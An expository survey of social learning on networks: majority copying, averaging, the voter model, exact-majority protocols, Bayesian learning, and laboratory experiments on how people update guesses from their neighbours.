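Without expansion, a network can fail to reach agreement, as happens on a ring. If two adjacent people start with the same opinion and both speak before their outer neighbours do, neither will ever change. Feldman and colleagues call them a blocking pair. Two particular people speak before two others with probability one sixth, so at p = 0.6 a given pair blocks with the right answer 6% of the time and with the wrong one 2.7% of the time. A ring of 1,001 people therefore has on average about 60 right blocking pairs and 27 wrong ones, so it almost never reaches agreement. Feldman and colleagues proved that a large ring still settles with a right majority, because the blocking pairs cut it into short segments that don't affect one another.

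They conjecture that any fixed limit on how many neighbours each person has is enough for the majority to end up right, and that strong expansion is enough for everyone to agree, though possibly on the wrong answer.

### Trees

Trees are connected networks without closed loops, such as a company's hierarchy. They are poor expanders, and some of their members may have a great many neighbours, so neither stage of the previous proof works for them. Bahrani, Immorlica and colleagues (2019), in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees*, proved that two kinds of large tree almost certainly settle with a right majority after a silent start:

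- Preferential-attachment trees grow by one member at a time. Each newcomer links to one existing member, and is more likely to choose someone who already has many neighbours.
- Balanced trees have a root, and everyone except those at the ends of the branches has the same number of neighbours further out. All the branches end at the same distance from the root.

The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement, and no theorem about all trees could. A long line of people is a tree, and blocking pairs form on it just as they do on a ring.

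The first part of the proof works for every tree and shows that a correct majority forms early on. As before, it does this by showing that most pairs of members speak almost independently. If two people are far apart, one has not had time to affect the other. If they are close, the path between them usually includes someone with many neighbours. That person's announcement depends mainly on neighbours off the path, so it blocks influence along the path. Someone with 100 neighbours has only a 1 in 101 chance of speaking before hearing any of them. Bahrani and colleagues show that the chance of such a person announcing the wrong answer during this stage is at most of order one divided by the number of neighbours. The remaining pairs are close together with only poorly connected people between them, and a tree can't contain many such pairs.

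This majority might later disappear. On an expander it grows until everyone agrees, but on a tree Bahrani and colleagues have to show that most people have stopped changing by the time the majority exists. In a preferential-attachment tree, most members sit on small branches attached to someone with many neighbours. That person almost certainly settles early, and the branch settles soon afterwards. In a balanced tree, people near the ends of the branches settle first, and enough of their neighbours further out are fixed to keep most of the tree from changing.

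Researchers conjecture that opinions in every large tree settle with a correct majority. To prove this, they still need to show that opinions in an arbitrary tree settle quickly enough.

### Random networks

In random networks, the outcome depends on how the average degree grows with the number of people, n. Mohan and Prałat's theorems for silent starts cover almost the whole range above the point where the network becomes connected.

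| Average degree | Outcome for large n |
|---|---|
| below log n by a growing margin | some people have no neighbours, so the group almost certainly doesn't agree |
| above log n by a growing margin, but a shrinking share of n | everyone almost certainly ends up right |
| a fixed share of n | everyone may end up right or wrong, each with a probability that doesn't vanish |

If the average degree is much larger than log n but still a shrinking share of n, the process ends as soon as the last member speaks for the first time. In a group of a million, that takes about 14 million steps, since many people speak repeatedly before others speak at all.

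The proof follows the announcements as they accumulate. Take a million people with an average of 100 neighbours each and p = 0.6.

1. Any two people are linked with probability 1 in 10,000, so among the first 500 speakers only about 2.5% have heard anyone. Nearly all the others announce their own starting opinions, and about 60% of these are right.
2. Later speakers have heard a few earlier ones. Someone who has heard nobody is right with probability p. Someone who has heard one person copies that person, so they are as likely to be right as a random earlier speaker. Someone who has heard two or more does better than that. The right answer therefore keeps its lead as the number of speakers grows.
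3. Eventually, new speakers have heard so many people that almost all of them hear a right majority. They soon outnumber the early speakers, who correct their errors when they wake again.

When the average number of neighbours is close to log n, some people have so few that they might hear mostly wrong answers even when nearly everyone is right. Mohan and Prałat show that such people are almost never neighbours of one another and never share a neighbour. The well-connected people therefore reach the truth first, and the others copy it from them.

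In a dense network, the first step fails. Suppose each pair is linked with a fixed probability r. When i people have spoken and agree, the next new speaker has heard at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁱ. If this happens every time, everyone copies the first speaker. The probability of a wrong agreement is therefore at least

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − r)] × [1 − (1 − r)²] × [1 − (1 − r)³] × …

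For r = ½ and p = 0.6 this is 11.6%. Mohan and Prałat simplify the product to the slightly weaker bound (1 − p) × r^(1/r), which gives the 10% mentioned at the start. At r = 0.1 the simpler bound is only 4 in 100 billion, so it proves that the risk doesn't vanish but is little help in estimating its size. Nobody knows the exact probability of a wrong result, or whether dense networks almost always reach agreement.

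### Guinea pigs and celebrities

Rational people can also fall into a cascade on a complete network, but a few independent opinions are enough to prevent this. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (Guo, Xiong and Gao, 2026) studies people who speak once each in random order, know the whole network and the order of speaking, and draw the best possible conclusion from what they hear. As the group grows, almost everyone can learn the truth only if the largest set of people with no links among them also grows without limit. In a complete network everyone is linked to everyone else, so no such set has more than one member.

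The remedy is to add people with only one neighbour, whom Guo and colleagues call guinea pigs. In a complete network of a million people, we could choose 100 members and give each 100 guinea pigs, which adds only 1% to the population. Guinea pigs who speak before their neighbour announce their own opinions, so the chosen members hear dozens of independent opinions. Everyone who speaks later can then learn from the chosen members.

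Another design links a few celebrities to all the ordinary members, with no other links. With 100 celebrities and a million ordinary members, the first celebrity to speak has typically heard thousands of independent opinions. This network also works for people who copy the majority after a silent start, for the same reason the star does. But if celebrities make up a fixed share of the population, the first of them may speak after hearing only a few people, and rational listeners can then follow a mistaken celebrity.

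Guinea pigs don't reliably lead majority copiers to the right answer. Feldman and colleagues describe a network with a central group of 200,000 people, each of whom has 1,000 followers who act as guinea pigs. The central group can still agree on the wrong answer. A theorem of Guo and colleagues implies that rational members of the central group would almost all be right in large networks of this kind, because they know that their followers' early announcements are independent and that most of the other announcements are copies. A majority copier gives every announcement the same weight, so 200,000 people repeating one opinion can outvote 1,000 followers with independent opinions.

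## Which rules for learning from neighbours keep the truth, and which do people follow?

A majority copier passes on an opinion without showing how much evidence supports it. Some rules that let people pass on more information, or use what they hear differently, keep the truth on networks where majority dynamics loses it. But laboratory experiments suggest that many people behave more like majority copiers.

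### Averaging

In 1974 Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which each person's opinion is a number. People start at 1 if they have the right answer and 0 if they have the wrong one. In every round, each person replaces their number with the average of their own and their neighbours' numbers. A person whose number ends above one half chooses the right answer.

In the five-person network, suppose again that Ben and Cleo start wrong. After one round, Ada and Ben are at 1/3, Cleo is at 1/2, Dan is at 2/3 and Eve is still at 1. Eventually all five reach 8/15, or about 53%, so they all choose the right answer. From the same start, majority dynamics ended with three of the five choosing the wrong answer.

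The 8/15 comes from weighting each person's number by how many people they average over, including themselves. Averaging never changes the total of these weighted numbers. Ada averages over three people, so three times her new number is the sum of the three numbers she saw. When we add this up for everyone, each old number appears once for every person who saw it, which gives the same total as before. In a connected network everyone's numbers converge, so the common value must be the weighted mean of the starting numbers. The weights are 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, and the three people who start out right have 8 of the 15 units.

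In this network any three people have at least 8 units and any two have at most 7, so averaging always agrees with a direct vote. It also agrees whenever everyone has the same number of neighbours, because the weights are then equal. Mossel and Tamuz note that equal weights make the final average as accurate as possible. On a large ring at p = 0.6, averaging brings everyone to the truth, while majority copying leaves a third of the group wrong forever. But averaging on a ring is slow. Among 1,001 people, the broadest differences take more than 50,000 rounds to halve.

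Unequal weights can make averaging fail. In a star with 1,001 outer members, the hub averages over 1,002 people and each outer member over two, so the hub has a third of the total weight. At p = 0.6, the hub starts out wrong 40% of the time, however large the star is. Average support for the truth then settles at about 40%, and everyone chooses the wrong answer, whereas majority dynamics on the same star finds the truth in every even round. An analyst who knew p could still work out the truth from the exact average.

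In the elders' network, the three elders together have 30% of the weight. At p = 2/3, if all three start out wrong, the average is 0.7 × 2/3, or about 47%, which is below half. Averaging therefore fails in 1 case out of 27, as majority copying does. At p = 0.6, two wrong elders are not enough to make averaging fail, so it fails 6.4% of the time, while majority copying fails 35.2% of the time.

*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) credits Golub and Jackson with the general result, from 2010, that averaging gives precise estimates in large networks if and only if nobody's position is too prominent. In the jury setting, if nobody has more than a share w of the weight, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the group is wrong with probability at most exp(−2(p − ½)²/w). At p = 0.6, with nobody above one part in a thousand, this bound is about 2 in a billion.

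If everyone's number of neighbours is capped, the largest weight shrinks to zero as a connected network grows. Averaging therefore keeps the truth on all such networks, but Tamuz and Tessler's conjecture about majority copying on them is still open.

Averaging requires people to pass on exact fractions. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) considers people who round their average to one of a fixed number of levels before reporting it. Small, closely linked groups can then hold a wrong answer forever, because rounding hides the small changes that would otherwise bring in information from outside. The same can happen under majority copying, which is the case with two levels.

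If one person in a connected network never changes their number, averaging also makes everyone else's converge to it. If any final numbers differed from it, the person furthest away would need neighbours who were equally far away, because their number is an average. The same would be true of those neighbours, and so on until the chain reached the stubborn person, whose distance is zero. Under majority copying, a lone stubborn dissenter on a ring converts nobody, because the two people next to them face at worst a tie.

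### Copying one neighbour at random

In each round of the voter model, each person copies one randomly chosen member of their neighbourhood, which includes themselves. Mossel and Tamuz show that a connected group always ends up unanimous, and that it is right with probability exactly p, whatever its size or network structure.

If people copy one neighbour at a time, chosen without regard to anyone's opinion, each person is right with probability p in every round, where p is the chance that a starting opinion is right. Nobody combines opinions, so each current opinion traces back to one person's starting opinion. For example, if Ada copied Cleo, who had copied Dan's starting opinion, Ada now holds that opinion.

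The voter model preserves the averaging model's weighted total only on average. From the usual five-person start, everyone ends up right with probability 8/15. Since the group always ends up unanimous, an analyst has only the shared final opinion to work from. The voter model fails both the final vote and the test of retention on every network.

### One extra bit of memory

A small change to the voter model removes the problem completely. Each person remembers whether their opinion is strong or weak, and all opinions start out strong. At each step, two randomly chosen neighbours meet:

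- If both have strong opinions and they disagree, both opinions become weak.
- If one has a strong opinion and the other a weak one, the strength passes to the second person, who adopts the first person's opinion. The first person keeps that opinion, but weakly.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

Published versions differ in the details. In the version Mossel and Tamuz describe, two people with weak, opposed opinions settle on one of those opinions at random. The rule about passing on strength follows Draief and Vojnović's *Convergence Speed of Binary Interval Consensus* (2012).

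Here is one run from the usual start, with capitals for strong opinions (R for right, W for wrong) and small letters for weak ones.

| Who meets | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | W | W | R | R |
| Cleo and Dan | R | W | w | r | R |
| Ada and Ben | r | w | w | r | R |
| Dan and Eve | r | w | w | R | r |
| Cleo and Dan | r | w | R | r | r |
| Ben and Cleo | r | R | r | r | r |

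A different order of meetings could take longer, and some people might switch to the wrong answer for a while, but the result would be the same. Strong opinions disappear only in opposed pairs, so the number of strong right opinions minus the number of strong wrong ones never changes. The difference is one here, because three people started right and two wrong. Strong opinions move around the network until the last strong wrong one has met a strong right one. The surviving strong opinion then keeps moving and converts everyone who is still weakly wrong.

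The rule therefore finds the exact starting majority on any connected network, including Berger's. The voter model also works through contact between pairs, so the difference in outcome comes from the extra bit, which prevents an opinion that has already cancelled against another from counting again. Majority copiers have no such safeguard, so one elder's starting opinion can count in a thousand groups.

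The method can be slow. *A population protocol for exact majority with O(log^{5/3} n) stabilization time* (2018) reports bounds that Mertzios and others proved for a version of this rule. If one unit of time contains about one meeting per person, the expected time for n people is at most of order n⁵ on any network, and at most of order (n log n) divided by the starting lead on a complete network. In the jury setting the lead is a fixed share of n, so the time on a complete network grows only like log n. Near-ties take much longer, but more memory helps. *Population protocols for leader election and exact majority with O(log^2 n) states* (2017) describes a faster rule, which takes time of order log² n but needs a number of states per person that also grows like log² n.

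### What rational people could learn

Economists usually compare such rules with a Bayesian ideal, in which people draw the best possible conclusion from everything they have seen. In the simplest version, each person announces in every round how likely they think the answer is to be +1, given their own starting opinion and all their neighbours' past announcements. Each person knows the network and knows that everyone else reasons the same way.

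Mossel and Tamuz show that in a connected network everyone's announcements converge to the same probability. If the starting opinions are independent given the truth, this is the probability people would reach by pooling them all. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel proved in 2003 that rational people in a setting of this kind learn the truth in finite time.

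Independence matters because it lets us add up the evidence. Each right opinion multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by p/(1 − p), and each wrong opinion divides them by the same factor, so on a logarithmic scale each person adds or subtracts the same amount.

1. Nobody's own contribution can tell them anything more about what the pooled evidence would imply. If it could, they would have announced a different probability.
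2. So, given the agreed probability, each person's contribution is uncorrelated with the pooled probability. Adding up the contributions, the total evidence is uncorrelated with it too.
3. But the pooled probability always rises with the total evidence. A quantity can be uncorrelated with something that always rises with it only if it doesn't vary at all. The agreed probability therefore determines the total evidence, and nothing remains to be learned.

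At p = 0.6, the five people in the example end up 60% sure of the right answer. Each was just as sure of their own opinion at the start, but their confidence now reflects all five opinions, which favour the right answer by only three to two.

Without independence, people can agree and still learn nothing about the right answer. In an example from Mossel and Tamuz, two people each toss a fair coin in private and try to work out whether their results differ. Each says the probability is 50%, hears the other say the same, and never has a reason to change that estimate, although the two results together would give the answer.

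The table shows how often the final vote is wrong under each rule at p = 0.6, using even-numbered rounds for majority dynamics and groups of four in the elders' network.

| Rule | Five-person network | Large star | Large elders' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority dynamics (synchronous) | 35.2% | almost never | 35.2% |
| Averaging | 31.7% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Copying one random neighbour | 40% | 40% | 40% |
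| Strong and weak opinions | 31.7% | almost never | almost never |
| Exchanging rational beliefs | 31.7% | almost never | almost never |

### Seeing only what others choose

People often see what others choose without learning how sure they are. Agreement then guarantees much less, as in the cascades described earlier. Mossel and Tamuz imagine a large population in which everyone's starting opinion is right with probability 2/3. The first hundred people form a Senate, which pools its members' opinions perfectly. Everyone else hears only the Senate's verdict, and they all follow it because it is much better evidence than their own opinion. The Senate is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, so the whole population is wrong equally often, however large it is.

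Rational people who keep watching their neighbours' choices on a network with two-way links do better than this. Anyone could imitate a neighbour, so in the long run nobody's choices are less accurate than a neighbour's, and everyone in a connected network ends up equally accurate. A person with many neighbours hears many independent opinions at the start and almost certainly learns the truth, so everyone else eventually does about as well.

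Rational learning would lead the elders' network to the truth. When the elders switch to the right answer after the first round, majority copiers in the groups outvote them, but rational members would realise how much the elders had just seen and follow them.

Mossel, Sly and Tamuz proved that on every large connected network, people almost certainly all learn the truth if the strength of their initial evidence varies in a way that rules out exact ties. For networks without hubs, the proof supposes that final choices are sometimes wrong and considers the worst case, an infinite network with a limit on how many neighbours each person has. Distant parts of this network produce almost independent estimates of the truth, each nearly as good as the final choices. Someone eventually has access to three such estimates and can combine them into one more accurate than the final choices were assumed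 to be, which is a contradiction.

Ties can prevent such learning. Mossel and Tamuz give the example of a long line of people who each start out right with probability 2/3 and follow their own starting opinion when the evidence is balanced. As on the ring, anyone with a neighbour who started with the same opinion never switches. About 18.5% of people start out wrong next to someone else who is wrong, so they stay wrong forever. By the same reasoning, at least 59% stay right forever, so a final majority vote would still be correct.

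Rational learning also requires a lot of calculation. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that if a computer took one second to work out the ideal guesses in a seven-person experiment, it would take about 377 million years to do so while allowing for the chance that others make mistakes.

### Do people copy the majority?

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested how people learn in two experiments that closely match the jury setting. One involved 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011, and the other involved 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, in 2017.

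Seven people at a time took positions in a network, which they could see on paper. The experimenters chose one of two bags at random, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen bag, so their evidence was right with probability 5/7. In every round, each person saw all their neighbours' past guesses and then guessed which bag it was. A game lasted six rounds on average. A villager earned 100 rupees if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct. Together with the 20-rupee fee for taking part, this was just under a day's wage.

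Rational people and majority copiers behave the same way in the first two rounds. In the first, they guess according to their own ball, and in the second, they follow the majority of the guesses they can see, including their own. To tell the two apart, the researchers designed the networks so that the two rules would lead to different guesses in later rounds.

| What people did | India | Mexico | Rational people |
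|---|---|---|---|
| A closely linked group kept a wrong answer when rational people would have changed it | 94.6% | 30.3% | never |
| Someone failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% | never |
| Someone reacted to a neighbour who could no longer tell them anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% | never |
| Someone had enough information to know the majority of the seven balls, but still changed their guess as a majority copier would | 94.5% | 60.0% | never |

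Chandrasekhar and colleagues call the closely linked groups clans. They are clusters of the kind described earlier, so if all members of a clan share a wrong answer and copy the majority, they keep that answer forever.

*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrected the theory behind the second row. A rational person should always copy a better-informed neighbour only if that neighbour is also better informed than all their other neighbours. Otherwise, news may reach both of them at the same time through someone else, in which case waiting to copy wastes a round. The correction affects one position in one of the three networks, and Agranov and colleagues found that it leaves the experimental results unchanged.

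Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated what mixture of rational people and majority copiers would best explain whole games. They put the share of rational people at 10% in India and 50% in Mexico. These estimates are imprecise. The Mexican estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%. The model also allows for only two types, so someone who trusted their own ball too much, for example, had to count as one or the other. Even in the second round, about 13% of guesses differed from the one both types should make.

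Clans remain a problem when a population mixes rational people with majority copiers. In a clan of three people who each start out right with probability 5/7, the chance that all three are majority copiers and start out wrong is 1.7% if 10% of the population is rational, and still 0.3% if 50% is. A large network with many separate small clans will therefore almost certainly contain some that stay wrong forever, however clever everyone else is.

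Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority copying on maps of the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with each household having a 60% chance of starting out right (p = 0.6). On average, copying roughly halved the share of households that were wrong, from 40% at the start to 20% to 25% who stayed wrong permanently. The highest share left permanently wrong was over 45%. A majority vote in the typical village would still have been correct.

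Earlier experiments used even smaller groups. Choi, Gale and Kariv's 2005 work used three-person networks, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe it as consistent with rational learning. *Networks* (2016), however, cites Choi, Gale and Kariv's 2008 work as evidence that people are far from rational even in very small networks. Corazzini and others asked people in groups of four to estimate the average of their starting numbers and let them pass on any number they liked. The participants' estimates showed that they had counted some starting numbers more than once, as people do when they average their neighbours' numbers.

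People also seem to neglect where information comes from. In *News We Like to Share*, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) let laboratory participants share news over a network before voting. Participants shared news that favoured their own party more often than other news, and they took biased news at face value when they voted. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, by contrast, studied a rule under which people pass on information together with its original source, so others can avoid counting it twice.

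### When people want to agree

Experiments on well-connected minorities use a different setting, in which there is no correct answer. Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, put 36 students in a network and gave them one minute to agree on red or blue. Everyone could see their neighbours' current colours and change their own at any time. The students earned money only if all 36 agreed, but some earned more for red and others more for blue, for instance $1.25 for one colour and $0.75 for the other.

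In 27 of the 81 games, the researchers gave one colour preference to the 6, 9 or 14 people with the most neighbours and the opposite preference to everyone else. The group reached agreement in 24 of these games, always on the colour that the well-connected minority preferred, even though most people began with the majority's colour.

This resembles the majority illusion, but the students did more than copy majorities. They could see how many neighbours each of their neighbours had, and in a survey afterwards, 27 of them mentioned following well-connected neighbours or holding out longer when they were well connected themselves. Giving in was also sensible, because a smaller payment was better than none. The games show that a small minority in central positions can win when people want to agree, but not that it could talk others out of a correct belief they had a reason to keep.

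In the other 54 games, two groups of 18 had opposite preferences. They agreed in 14 of 18 games when most links ran between the groups, but in only 17 of 36 games when links ran mainly within the groups or were evenly balanced. So links within a group of like-minded people seem to slow agreement in practice, as they do in the theory.

### From seven people to a large network

Experiments with seven people can measure the rule that individuals follow. The theorems then describe what that rule would do in a network of a million, provided people there still follow it. The experiments can't show on their own that copying makes a large group lose the truth, because even a direct vote of seven people, each right with probability 5/7, is wrong 10.8% of the time.

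That step is uncertain because small departures from the rule can change the result. If a clan of three people are all wrong and each has two right neighbours outside it, one accidental switch can correct them all. The other two would then each see three right neighbours and one wrong one, so they would switch too. If people departed from the rule 13% of the time in every round, the chance of at least one such accident within ten rounds would be about 98%. The Indian clans held on to wrong answers far more firmly than that rate would suggest, so mistakes may be rarer when a person's closest neighbours all agree. Games of about six rounds can't show whether a clan would stay wrong for a hundred.

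The laboratory experiments also left out much of what people normally use to judge one another. The participants in India and Mexico were anonymous, could exchange only guesses, and knew that everyone's evidence was equally good. Outside the laboratory, people can explain their reasons and say where they heard something, which might let them avoid counting the same evidence twice. But they usually don't know the whole network, which would make it harder for even a rational person to tell whose opinions are copies.
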